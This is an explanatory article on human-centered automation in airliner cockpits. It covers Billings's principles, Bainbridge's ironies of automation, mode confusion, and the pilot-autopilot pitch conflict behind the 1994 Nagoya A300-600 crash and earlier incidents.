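# Human-centered automation in aviation, from Billings's principles to joint cognitive systems and learned automation

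## What was automated in the cockpit, and why did it call for principles?

Human-centered automation is automation that cooperates with human operators, keeps them involved and informed, and leaves them in command. The idea took shape in airline cockpits. Billings (1991) set it out in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written for NASA, the American space agency, whose Ames Research Center in California also studied how pilots work with their equipment. NASA does research but does not regulate aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety rules for aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets them in Europe.

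### The equipment

Two pilots in an airliner at 35,000 feet, about 120 miles from their destination, have to descend, slow down and reach the start of a runway. Flying by hand, they would use the control column or stick to tilt the nose and bank the wings, and levers to set engine thrust. The effects of these controls interact, since lowering the nose without reducing thrust also makes the airplane speed up.

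The autopilot moves the control surfaces in the pilot's place. The first autopilots did little more than hold the wings level. The one Wiley Post used on his solo flight around the world in 1933 steadied the airplane in pitch, roll and yaw, and later ones could also hold an altitude or heading and follow radio beams down to a runway. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers for the pilot. The flight director computes the pitch and bank that would put the airplane on the chosen path and displays them as bars on the attitude instrument. The pilot then moves the controls to follow the bars. Pilots set all of this from the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons at the top center of the instrument panel, where for this descent they might dial in 5,000 feet and 250 knots. The autopilot, autothrottle, flight director and mode control panel together make up the autoflight system.

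The flight management system (FMS) is one level above the autoflight system. It stores the route and its altitude and speed limits, and directs the autoflight system to follow them. It uses the airplane's weight, the predicted wind and the limits on the arrival route to calculate where the descent should begin and what path to follow. Pilots enter data through a keypad with a small screen. The FMS on the MD-11, a long-range jet from 1990, held 32,500 navigation points and spread its information over 50 screen pages.

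In older jets, the pilot's controls were connected to the control surfaces mechanically or hydraulically. In a fly-by-wire airplane such as the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the surfaces, so the pilot's inputs pass through software even in "manual" flight. This lets designers add envelope protection, which stops or discourages inputs that would take the airplane past set limits of speed, angle or load.

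### Modes

A mode is a setting of the autoflight system that determines what the system controls and what target it aims for. The airplane can make the descent to 5,000 feet in several modes. In vertical speed mode, the pilot picks a rate of descent, say 1,500 feet a minute. The autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold that rate, and the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the airspeed. In the A320's open descent mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the airspeed, which determines the rate of descent. Under FMS guidance, the airplane follows a computed path. These descents look much the same from the pilot's seat for long stretches, but the modes differ in what controls the airspeed and in what happens when a pilot intervenes.

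The display can differ very little from one mode to another. Rudisill, in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, describes an A320 that approached Strasbourg at night in 1992 with "3.3" on its display. In flight path angle mode, that number means a slope of 3.3 degrees, but the airplane was in vertical speed mode, where it means a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At a ground speed of 170 knots, or about 17,200 feet a minute, an airplane on a 3.3-degree slope descends roughly 1,000 feet a minute (17,200 × tan 3.3°), while a descent of 3,300 feet a minute makes a slope of nearly 11 degrees. The airplane hit the ground and 87 people died. A similar mistake had occurred on an approach to San Diego in 1990, but a ground proximity warning alerted the pilots in time. The Strasbourg airplane had no such device. A pilot's mistaken belief about which mode is active or what it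 will do next is called mode confusion.

Billings suspected a similar problem in the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, where the pilot flying seems to have realized too late that both flight directors had to leave open descent mode. The cockpit displayed the mode in text. Billings attributed the problem to pilots' poor understanding of systems that interact in complicated ways.

### What a regulator approves

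Before airlines can carry passengers in a new aircraft model, its maker must obtain type certification, the regulator's approval of the design against published airworthiness rules. In the United States, the rules for airliners are in part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. One of them, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires quick disengagement controls for the autopilot on both control wheels and for the autothrottle on the thrust levers. The maker uses failure analyses, simulator sessions and flight tests to show compliance. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to show compliance with this rule, and makers may propose another. Europe has a parallel rule book, and EASA proposed revising its paragraph 25.1329 to correspond to the American one. An inspector can see whether a disconnect button is present, but it is much harder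 to check whether a tired crew will know which mode is active.

All the equipment described so far follows rules that engineers wrote. A learned system's behavior instead comes from training on data or simulated experience, so there may be no written rule to include in a manual.

### The early warnings

People had doubts about cockpit automation before most of this equipment existed. According to Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, the researcher E. Edwards complained in 1976 that designers had no clear philosophy of the partnership between pilot and machine and tended to automate a subsystem because they could, whether or not automating it was desirable.

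Wiener and Curry (1980) centered their paper, *Flight-Deck Automation*, on that complaint. They wrote that microprocessors had made it possible to automate almost any cockpit function, and that the open question was whether designers should. But they also saw benefits in the technology, crediting the ground proximity warning system, which Congress had made compulsory in the 1970s, with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain, despite its many false alarms. They also thought automation was a very good investment. By one analysis, a 3% fuel saving could raise a large American airline's profits by 23%.

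Wiener and Curry disputed the belief that automating a task removes human error from it. Their clearest example is a Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller airplane, that took off from Los Angeles with an automatic feathering device. This device senses a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, so that the crew cannot shut down the wrong engine in the rush. A broken hydraulic hose triggered it on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the airplane came down in the Pacific. In a less serious case, a crew south of the equator typed a northern latitude into the navigation system, did not notice until after takeoff, and had to turn back. Wiener and Curry also distinguished automated control, which the pilot has to monitor, from automated monitoring, such as a warning system that checks what the pilot does. A design can have much of one and little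 of the other.

They admitted that their evidence was thin in places. For several incidents, they could not tell how much of the blame lay with the hardware and how much with the way the crew had set it up. They had no accident to cite for the loss of flying skill, only reports from people who trained pilots. One training manager had doubled the en route training for first officers who moved from the highly automated L-1011 to command of the older 707. Much of the paper is a list of research questions, some of them shrewd. For instance, they suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be worse than unreliable equipment, because crews would trust it and be unready when it failed.

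Three years later, Bainbridge (1983) turned these worries into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that when designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate all they can, the operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of the process, which people keep by applying it. It also requires a current picture of what the process is doing, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build one up. Someone who only watches has less of all three, but has to step in when something has gone wrong and the work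 is harder than usual.

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer is used because it decides faster, and on more variables, than people can. The most successful automatic systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practice.

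It is unclear how much of this applies to pilots. The vigilance experiments, as Wiener and Curry had already noted, mostly had people watch for simple signals such as a light, whereas a pilot checking the fuel has to combine distance, speed and burn rate. They considered it an open question whether attention to that sort of task decays in the same way. Aviation is harder in one respect, because Bainbridge's simplest remedy for a failing process was to shut it down automatically, which is impossible for an aircraft in flight.

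*Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review by Barry Strauch that borrows Bainbridge's title, compares her argument with later accidents. Strauch had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. In one of the cases, a China Airlines 747 lost power in an engine at 41,000 feet in 1985. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections, which masked the problem until the autopilot reached its limits. The airplane then went into a spiral dive, and the crew only just recovered.

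Three other crews had left the airspeed to the autothrottle on approach and failed to notice that it was wrong. A DC-10 touched down in New York in 1984 about 30 knots too fast. A 737 near Amsterdam in 2009 slowed to 107 knots, although the crew had selected 144. At San Francisco in 2013, a 777 hit the edge of the runway after its autothrottle had switched to a mode that no longer controlled speed. Strauch counts the repetition as a new irony, because the error recurred even though the industry had read the earlier reports.

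Strauch chose these accidents because they fit Bainbridge's mechanism, so they show that it is real but reveal little about how common it is. Bainbridge's idea is still in use. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply it to their own field's reliance on training, procedures and design.

### The workload paradox

Airlines had bought automation partly to reduce the crew's workload. But Billings reported from field studies that automation may reduce workload in cruise, when it is already low, and increase it during climbs and descents near an airport, when it is high.

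In cruise at 35,000 feet, the flight management system (FMS) navigates and the pilots have time to spare. If the controller changes the route at 9,000 feet during the descent, one pilot has to find the right page, type the change, check it and confirm it. That pilot is looking down at a small screen just when both pilots should be looking out for other traffic and checking on each other. Billings noted that an appreciable number of pilots preferred to leave the FMS alone below 10,000 feet. This freed their attention, but they lost some of the system's help, such as its stored altitude restrictions. Newer systems eased the problem a little. On some, entering a new arrival runway changed the rest of the route automatically.

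Older experiments suggest the same, though they are small. Gawron cites a 1962 simulator study of two pilots in which more automation meant less work, but the workload was heaviest at the transitions between phases of flight. A 1980 study found that workload at touchdown was no lower with autopilots than with manual flying.

Billings cautioned that it was not clear whether the extra work was inherent in automation or came from clumsy interfaces. Studies of the time rarely separated these causes. If the extra work is inherent, designers should automate less of the busy phases, but if it comes from the keypad, they should replace the keypad.

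### A good safety record and a new kind of accident

Billings did not present any of this as a safety crisis. By 1991, highly automated airliners with two-pilot crews had been flying for ten years, and American accident rates had stayed level or fallen over that time. He found no evidence that flying had become less safe and some evidence that it had become safer.

The record has improved further since then. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) groups jets into generations by their equipment and gives ten-year average rates of fatal accidents.

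| Generation | Main change in equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Second, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays and FMS | 0.14 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 |

These figures cannot isolate the effect of automation. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its airplanes made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. The second-generation rate also comes from an earlier period than the other two, because Airbus plots a generation only for years in which it makes more than a million flights. Regulation, training and safety culture improved over the same decades, and Airbus gives them part of the credit. Still, a gap this wide is hard to reconcile with any claim that automation made flying more dangerous overall. Strauch concedes that accidents became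 rarer, noting that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge wrote, while by 2017 the country's most recent fatal jet airliner accident was the one at San Francisco four years earlier.

Billings therefore based the case for principles on a change in the kinds of accidents rather than on their total. Collisions with terrain had dropped sharply, but accidents arising from interactions between crews and automation had begun to appear. In some, a warning device failed after the crew had come to depend on it. In others, including the Bangalore accident, the equipment worked as designed, but in a mode that did not suit the situation. Billings called these "a new class of potentially preventable mishaps". Traffic growth made them more urgent. Forecasters expected passenger numbers to rise by 75% by the end of the century. If flights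 increased at the same rate, an unchanged accident rate would mean seven accidents for every four before.

The airlines had reached a similar view. In 1989 the Air Transport Association, which represented the American carriers, put automation first in a national plan for improving safety through human factors. According to the plan, the industry had believed during the 1970s and early 1980s that it should automate as much as possible. Many of the expected benefits had followed, but incidents and accidents now cast doubt on that assumption. The association's fundamental concern was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation" that would describe when to give a task to the machine and when to give it to the pilot. Billings said the plan was a large part of the motive for the 1991 report, whose principles start from the pilot's responsibility for the flight.

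## What did Charles Billings propose?

Billings presented his principles as consequences of one assumption, that the pilot in command bears final responsibility for the safety of the flight. The pilot therefore has to be in command of everything that affects it, including the automation. From this he drew six corollaries about the information pilots and automation need about each other.

### From responsibility to command

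The assumption comes from American regulations, which hold the pilot in command responsible and give the pilot what Billings called "essentially unlimited authority" to meet that responsibility. He treated this as axiomatic in civil aviation.

To get from responsibility to command, Billings needed the further claim that nobody should have to answer for what they cannot control. He asserted briefly in 1991 that pilots and air traffic controllers must keep authority if they are to keep responsibility. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who later wrote a book chapter with him, recalls a fuller version in *Human-centred automation for ATM*. In Dekker's account, Billings objected that the human controller would take the blame in the end, and that you cannot "hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority".

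This argument is persuasive as a point about fairness, but it also supports changing the law. If some of the authority has already moved into the software, a legislature could restore the balance by moving some of the responsibility to the manufacturer. Billings reached his conclusion because he treated the law as fixed and considered changing only the design.

### The six corollaries

The first corollary is that the pilot must be involved. A commander needs an active role, which can mean flying the airplane or managing the people and machines that fly it. In 1991 Billings treated this almost as part of the meaning of command. In a 1997 workshop talk, reposted as *Issues Concerning Human Centered* (2017), he gave the more practical reason that operators who have been out of the process cannot understand the problem and regain control when the machine fails. Bainbridge had made a similar point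 about process plants. Neither of Billings's arguments establishes how much involvement is enough. He expected pilots to resent, and find ways around, tasks that existed only to prove they were still awake. The tasks had to matter to the flight, and he admitted that such tasks would be hard to find on long ocean crossings.

The pilot must be informed to be involved, because decisions made without information are close to random. This is hard to dispute, but it sets no limit on how much information the pilot should get, and Billings added that too much could be at least as dangerous as too little.

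The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because automation fails, and digital computers fail in ways that are hard to foresee. This requirement does not follow from the pilot's command alone, since a commander would have much less reason to monitor a machine that never failed.

Monitoring in turn requires predictable automation. Pilots notice a fault by comparing the system's behavior with a mental model of what it normally does, so Billings wanted them to treat any unpredicted behavior as a malfunction. But a system can work exactly as its engineers intended and still surprise the crew. Bainbridge's point that people cannot check a faster computer in real time also applies. A designer can accept that pilots must be able to monitor the automation and still have no way to make monitoring possible.

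Billings wrote that the automation should monitor the pilot too, because people also fail. He put human error among the causes of roughly two-thirds of airline accidents. This corollary can conflict with the pilot's command, since software that can block a mistake can also block a deliberate decision. He preferred software that would question a dangerous action to software that would forbid it. He also pointed out that a computer cannot distinguish a pilot's conscious decision to do nothing from a failure to act.

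That is one reason for the last corollary, that each party must know the other's intent. In normal flight, pilots tell controllers their intentions by filing a flight plan and tell the FMS by loading the route. In an emergency, this communication becomes less certain. Billings cited a study of incident reports in which handling an in-flight emergency led to a second problem about a third of the time, usually one involving other aircraft. He thought better knowledge of intent would have prevented some of these second problems, but said he could not establish this from the data.

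Billings's principle that pilots must be in command fairly directly supports only two of his corollaries, that pilots must be involved and that they must be informed. The others depend on the fallibility of machines and people, so they would apply equally in a cockpit where pilot and computer had equal authority.

### Control, information and management

Billings sorted automation into three kinds, taking the first two from Delmar Fadden of Boeing. Control automation moves the airplane or runs its fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. Information automation covers displays, alerts, navigation aids and digital messages to and from the ground. Billings added management automation, which accepts goals from the pilot and directs the other two kinds to carry them out. The FMS is the main example.

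Billings drew the pilot's work as a set of nested control loops. In the inner loop, a pilot flying by hand watches the attitude instrument and makes constant small corrections to hold the nose and wings in position. When the autopilot takes over, the pilot moves to an intermediate loop and selects a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent on the mode control panel. With the FMS engaged, the pilot works in an outer loop, entering a route and checking now and then that the airplane is following it. Each step outward lowers what Billings called the bandwidth of the task, roughly how often the pilot has to act, but it also adds displays to watch and another system to understand. When weather, controllers or the airline disrupt the plan, the pilot has to work through all of those layers to change it.

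Billings also distinguished management by consent from management by exception as ways of supervising automation. Under management by consent, the automation waits for approval before it starts a new phase of the flight. The A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruise altitude until a pilot enables it, and Billings knew of no earlier airplane that worked this way. Under management by exception, the automation goes ahead unless the pilot objects. Billings thought consent was the more promising way to keep pilots involved, but he worried that they would come to approve everything out of habit. He said researchers did not yet know how to prevent this.

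### Attributes that pull against each other

Billings then listed ten attributes that human-centered automation should have. At Fadden's suggestion he arranged them in pairs, because more of one often means less of the other.

Billings paired accountability with subordination. Accountable automation can explain its actions when the pilot asks. Subordinate automation takes command only in situations defined beforehand, and even then the pilot can easily countermand it. Automation that acts on its own initiative has more to explain than automation that only follows immediate orders, and it may have no time to do so. Billings suggested giving the explanation early. The collision avoidance system TCAS, for example, alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it advises a maneuver.

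Predictability conflicts with adaptability. In a 1976 incident, a wide-body jet was on final approach with its autopilot in a mode that let the pilot steer through the control column. Nobody noticed that the autopilot was still engaged. In this mode, the column commanded a rate of movement instead of moving the control surfaces directly. The airplane's nose rose to 14 degrees and its tail struck the runway. Some airlines disabled the mode in new airplanes to reduce the number of options. Automation that only appears unpredictable can also do harm. Some high-performance airplanes climbed so fast toward a selected altitude that their pilots doubted the autopilot would level off. When the pilots intervened to slow the climb, they cancelled the function that would have leveled the airplane.

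Comprehensibility conflicts with flexibility, since every extra option is one more thing to understand. Billings cited military studies in which pilots of advanced strike aircraft used only a few of the available attack modes and became extremely proficient in those. He did not include simplicity among the ten, though he wrote that he could well have done so. A function that is simple enough may not need automating.

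Dependability and informativeness conflict most clearly in alarms. Making a warning system more sensitive means it misses fewer dangers but gives more false alarms. A more elaborate algorithm can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, but its complexity makes the system less reliable. Early ground proximity warning systems gave false alarms so often that some crews ignored or disabled them, and at least two accidents followed.

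Billings wanted as much error resistance and error tolerance as possible, and the two do not conflict. Error resistance makes a mistake hard to commit, and error tolerance catches it or limits the damage. On two occasions, pilots of a twin-engine airliner shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after takeoff, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controllers. An error-resistant design would make the two sets of controls hard to confuse, and an error-tolerant one would ask for confirmation before cutting the fuel.

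Billings told designers to err on the side of keeping the pilot in the loop when they had to compromise. He also roughly ranked his principles. Because pilots must be informed to command, he called accountability important and comprehensibility critical, and wrote that designers must not sacrifice comprehensibility for flexibility.

### What the guidelines ask of a designer

Some of the guidelines are specific enough to apply to particular devices. Billings wrote that control automation should never fail silently and should not be able to make a bad situation worse. By this standard he criticized certain electronic engine controllers, which cut an overspeeding engine to idle without checking whether the other engines were working. He also wanted pilots to be able to exceed normal operating limits in an emergency, the point at issue in the dispute over hard and soft limits. To keep crews involved,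 he suggested that designers might have them enter or verify the critical approach speeds that the FMS otherwise looks up automatically.

For information automation, Billings told designers to assume that pilots will rely on reliable equipment, "because they will". Pilots therefore have to be able to see the status of the automation as well as the status of whatever it controls. On a panel that stays dark when all is well, an unlit light can also mean that the light has failed. He proposed removing much of the detail from the main flight display during cruise, as long as pilots could still monitor the autopilot and take over quickly.

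Billings wanted management automation to make an airplane as easy to manage as it is to fly. The flight management system (FMS) of the time rejected badly formatted entries without giving a reason, and he asked why it didn't display the error if it could identify it. He also wanted the FMS to show the consequences of a new clearance before the pilot accepted it, and to change the flight plan only with the pilot's active consent.

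Billings was cautious about artificial intelligence, which he described as an exciting promise whose limits nobody yet understood. He expected "smart" systems to enter the cockpit slowly, after long trials in less critical settings, and to begin with jobs such as managing an electronic library. He defined automation as a tool and allowed that it might have some capacity to learn. But he thought that systems that make decisions should probably not be adaptable, because adapting would make them less predictable. He conceded that captains get used to inexperienced copilots who learn on the job, but thought they would have less confidence in a machine whose inner workings were less clear to them. He also warned that pilots might come to trust a machine's decisions, and that a poor decision could be much harder to detect than a faulty pump.

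### Testing the principles on an MD-11

The MD-11 shows how the principles apply to a real design. Douglas wanted to reduce the crew's workload. Its strategy, according to the company's chief of MD-11 operations, was that if you know what you want the pilot to do, "don't tell him, do it". Computers called aircraft system controllers therefore handle many failures by themselves.

Suppose hydraulic system A loses its fluid. The controller detects the low quantity and shuts off the system's two pumps. An alert appears, and a button lights up on the systems panel. When a pilot presses the button, a diagram shows the empty reservoir, the stopped pumps and a list of consequences for the rest of the flight, such as a limit on flap settings for landing. The pilots can switch the hydraulics to manual operation and reverse what the controller did, though Douglas did not encourage this.

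Billings discussed this function at some length but did not grade it. The grades below apply his principles to his description.

| Principle | What happens in the hydraulic failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot is in command | The pilot can reverse the action, but the controller does not ask for consent | Partly met |
| The pilot is involved | The controller finds the fault and responds to it alone | Not met |
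| The pilot is informed | The display gives the fault, the action taken and the consequences | Met |
| The pilot can monitor the automation | An alert appears if the controller fails, but a broken sensor can produce the same diagram as a real leak | Partly met |
| The automation is predictable | The controller applies a fixed response to low fluid | Met for this fault |
| The automation monitors the pilot | The pilot has taken no action to check, and switching to manual removes the controller's protection | Not met |
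| Each knows the other's intent | The pilot can see what the controller did, but the controller responds to the fluid level whatever the crew is planning | Partly met |

Douglas could dispute the grade for involvement. A crew that does not have to manage the pumps has more attention for flying and navigating, so the automation may increase the crew's involvement in the flight while reducing it in the hydraulics. The principle is not specific about which kind of involvement counts. Requiring consent would be a middle course. The controller could propose to shut off the pumps and wait for a pilot to agree, but this would add a task during an emergency.

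Billings found the display very clear and thought the design had reduced workload. But he questioned whether such systems should act without consent, and he thought designers had a heavy responsibility to ensure that the automatic response is always appropriate and never makes matters worse. That may be fairly simple for a single leak but much harder for other faults. Douglas had chosen not to fully automate any action that would irreversibly affect the airplane's ability to complete its mission.

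### The 1996 report and the 1997 book

In his second NASA report, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) linked many incidents and a few serious accidents to four properties of the automation: complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Complexity is the number of parts and modes a pilot has to understand, and coupling is how much they affect one another. Autonomy is the automation's capacity to act without new instructions. He used "opacity" to mean inadequate feedback to the people in charge.

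Billings's 1991 account of the Bangalore crash fits most of these. The A320's autothrust stayed in idle descent mode as long as either of the two flight directors was on. The captain under examination had turned off his own but not the examiner's, so the engines remained at idle while the airspeed fell 25 knots below the normal approach speed. The pilots began to recover at 140 feet, which was too late. The account clearly shows coupling and autonomy, but opacity is less clear because the cockpit displayed both the mode and the airspeed. Billings wrote the account without the official report.

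Designers could look for the four properties in the equipment itself. In the 1997 talk *Issues Concerning Human Centered*, Billings counted ten modes for changing altitude on some airplanes and said that several interacted with or depended on other modes. He also observed that a programmer might need only a line or two of code to take authority away from the pilot.

The other addition was air traffic control. In 1991 Billings had considered it only where it affected the cockpit, but he was already uneasy about AERA 2, a planned system for automating control along air routes. Its planners said that controllers would remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, yet the controllers would have to assume that the computer's flight paths were free of conflicts. Dekker remembers Billings objecting to this same mismatch between responsibility and authority.

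*Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1997) expanded the NASA reports and included a chapter on future designs, *Advanced and novel automation concepts for the future aviation system* (Billings and Dekker, 1996). In the book, Billings extrapolated from the cockpit to air traffic management, predicting that it would develop the same problems as it became more automated. In a chapter on automation in air traffic control, the National Academies cautioned that most of the evidence came from cockpits, with some from factories and process plants, and that controllers' work might have features of its own. One difference is that controllers direct many aircraft but don't fly them.

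### Objections and Billings's answers

Billings also argued that flights are safer with pilots in command, which their legal responsibility alone does not show. He wrote that people can cope with failures no designer foresaw because they are good at picking out signals from noise, reasoning under uncertainty and forming abstract concepts. In 1989 an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The crew reached Sioux City, where the airplane crashed during the landing attempt, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Investigators later found in simulations that nobody could have landed the damaged airplane successfully. Billings also cited an L-1011 whose crew landed safely at Los Angeles after a control surface fault for which no procedure existed.

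These cases show that pilots sometimes save airplanes that automation of the time could not have saved. They do not show how often this happens, and Billings called human error the dominant cause of accidents. Settling the matter would have required comparing the accidents pilots prevent with those they cause, but flights on which a pilot prevents an accident seldom enter the accident statistics. His claim that computers could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood domains was also a judgment about the technology of 1991. As a fallback, he placed the burden of proof on the designers of automation. Automation that bypasses the operators weakens their ability to recover from its failures, so he wanted designers to prove conclusively that such failures would not occur before anyone considered a different arrangement.

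Another objection is that the principles cannot help anyone decide whether an airplane should have a pilot, since they apply only after somebody has decided that it should. Billings wrote that a fully autonomous system is not human-centered "by definition", because people have no critical role in it once it has been designed. He set this limit on the concept openly, and he noted that no complex system of the time was at either extreme. Even a remotely controlled aircraft had a pilot, and its automation had to suit that pilot.

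In practice, the most important objection is that the principles include no measure of compliance. Billings did not say how much involvement is enough or how a regulator would test for it, so almost any manufacturer could claim to have followed him. He knew this happened, and in the 1997 talk he said the main mistake to avoid was conceiving a human-centered system and then building a technology-centered one.

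Billings replied in part that he had not written a designer's handbook. He considered automation as much an art as a science and called many of his own points arguable. He did propose having pilots of differing skill test the complete system in flight or in a simulator. He conceded that such trials are expensive and often come late in development, when the manufacturer is under extreme pressure to certify and deliver the airplane. Certification could also cover only some of the conditions, failures and pilots that the airplane would encounter in service, and he doubted that anyone would ever know conclusively whether the sample was adequate.

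## What happens when pilot and autopilot work against each other?

Billings wanted automation that a pilot could easily override. On the Airbus A300-600, a wide-body jet of the 1980s, a pilot could move the elevator by pushing the control column against an engaged autopilot, but the autopilot kept moving a second, more powerful surface the other way. This is an authority conflict, in which pilot and automation drive the aircraft toward different goals at the same time. Authority here means the power to move the controls and to prevail when pilot and automation command different things.

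### Two surfaces that set pitch

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, with a hinged flap, the elevator, along its rear edge. Both can raise or lower the nose. The pilot's column moves the elevator, which responds quickly. The whole stabilizer tilts more slowly, and pilots use it to trim the airplane, so that it holds its pitch with no force on the column. A pilot who has to keep pushing on the column presses a trim switch on the control wheel until the force goes away.

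The autopilot works in much the same way. An actuator moves the elevator, and if the elevator stays deflected, an automatic trim function tilts the stabilizer to take over the load. On the A300-600, a forward push of about 20 kg at low speed disconnected the actuator and gave the pilot control of the elevator. This was an override, meaning a pilot action that displaces the automation's command, whether or not it also switches the automation off. Here the autopilot stayed on and kept control of the stabilizer.

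Suppose the autopilot is set to climb and the pilot wants to descend. The pilot pushes, which moves the elevator nose-down and keeps the airplane below the autopilot's set path. The automatic trim responds by tilting the stabilizer nose-up, so the pilot has to push harder. For a while the two surfaces cancel out and the flight path looks about right. But the stabilizer and elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone, and a degree of stabilizer has much more effect than a degree of elevator, so eventually the pilot has no more elevator to use. If the pilot then relaxes the push, or adds thrust from engines that hang below the wing and so also raise the nose, the airplane pitches up sharply. The angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, can then become so large that the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

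### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines flight 140, an A300-600R from Taipei with 271 people on board, approached Nagoya at night in good visibility. The first officer had disconnected both autopilots and was flying by hand. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the next 100 seconds from the flight recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

| Seconds | Event | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down |
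|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the go lever at 1,070 feet | 5.3° | 0–1° |
| 13 | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| 32 | Stabilizer nears its limit at 880 feet | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots at 700 feet | 12.3° | Still nose-down |
| 52 | Stall protection raises thrust at 570 feet | 12.3° | 9.9° |
| 58 | Captain takes over | 12.3° | Column fully forward |
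| 66 | Captain applies go-around thrust | Starts to fall | Column still forward |
| 86 | Airplane peaks at 1,730 feet, stalled | 7.4° | Column still forward |
| 100 | Impact | | |

The go lever commands a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. On this airplane it sits below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as the thrust lever does when the pilot pulls it back. The first officer triggered it by accident. The flight director changed to go-around mode, thrust rose, and the airplane leveled off above the path to the runway. The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever and said to "disengage it". The first officer pushed the column forward to get back down.

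Then somebody engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot announced it, and the commission could not determine who did it. The commission thought the crew may have wanted to use the autopilots in landing mode to regain the descent path. But the flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too and started trimming for a climb.

The captain pointed out the go-around mode twice more. Pressing the landing mode button could not cancel it. The crew first had to select a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode, and the commission concluded that they had probably pressed only the landing mode button. The recorder also picked up three presses of the trim switch, apparently made by the first officer to relieve the force on the column, but the switch has no effect while an autopilot is engaged.

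For part of this time the crew seemed to be succeeding. As the stabilizer neared its limit, the airplane was descending at about 1,000 feet a minute toward a runway the pilots could see. The stabilizer had moved 7 degrees in about 18 seconds, and little in the cockpit drew attention to it. The position indicators and the turning trim wheels were on the center pedestal, in the dark. Airbus had originally designed a warning sound for stabilizer movement to work in both manual and automatic flight. When the British regulator asked Airbus to reduce the sound during automatic landings, Airbus removed it from all autopilot flight.

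Disconnecting the autopilots left the stabilizer where it was. Two seconds later the first officer said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." When the angle of attack passed 11.5 degrees, a function designed to prevent stalls raised the engines to full thrust. With the stabilizer so far nose-up, the extra thrust pitched the airplane up further. The captain took over, pushed the column to its forward limit and pulled the thrust back. The nose kept rising, so he gave up the landing and added thrust again. He used the trim switch only in short bursts, and the commission inferred that he never realized where the stabilizer was. The nose reached almost 53 degrees above the horizon before the airplane fell, and seven passengers survived.

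### The earlier incidents

This had happened to three other crews before, and all of them recovered. In March 1985 the crew of an A300-600 wanted to keep descending after the autopilot had leveled off at 4,200 feet. They evidently believed the autopilot was off. As they pushed on the control column, the stabilizer ran to its nose-up stop. The speed fell to 119 knots, and when the crew added power the nose rose to 24 degrees. The captain then trimmed by hand, which disengaged the autopilot.

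At Helsinki in January 1989, the captain of an older A300 triggered the go levers by accident, as also happened at Nagoya. He held the column forward because he did not want to alarm the passengers with a sudden climb. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew wound the trim back manually.

The worst of the three occurred at Moscow in February 1991. A controller ordered an A310, a shorter relative of the A300, to go around. The crew selected go-around mode deliberately, but the light airplane climbed steeply and the pilot pushed to moderate the climb. The autopilot moved the stabilizer to 12 degrees nose-up against 14 degrees of nose-down elevator. When the autopilot changed mode to level off, the pilot's continued push disconnected it, and the stabilizer stayed where it was. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The airplane went through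 four steep climbs, the last to 11,755 feet. The crew recovered after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim.

Airbus had responded to each event, mostly with advice. It sent operators a bulletin about overriding the autopilot in June 1985. In March 1988 it introduced a software change that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kg of force to the column in pitch, except in go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing. After Helsinki, Airbus added a caution to the manual and discussed the problem at a conference for operators. It was June 1993 before it offered software that would also disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, above 400 feet.

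Airbus classed the 1993 change as "Recommended", below "Mandatory". China Airlines received the notice in July and decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. None needed repair before the accident nine months later. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the airplane out of trouble. It did not blame the delay entirely on the airline, because Airbus had never clearly explained the technical background of the three incidents, and the French authorities had not ordered the change. They ordered it in August 1994.

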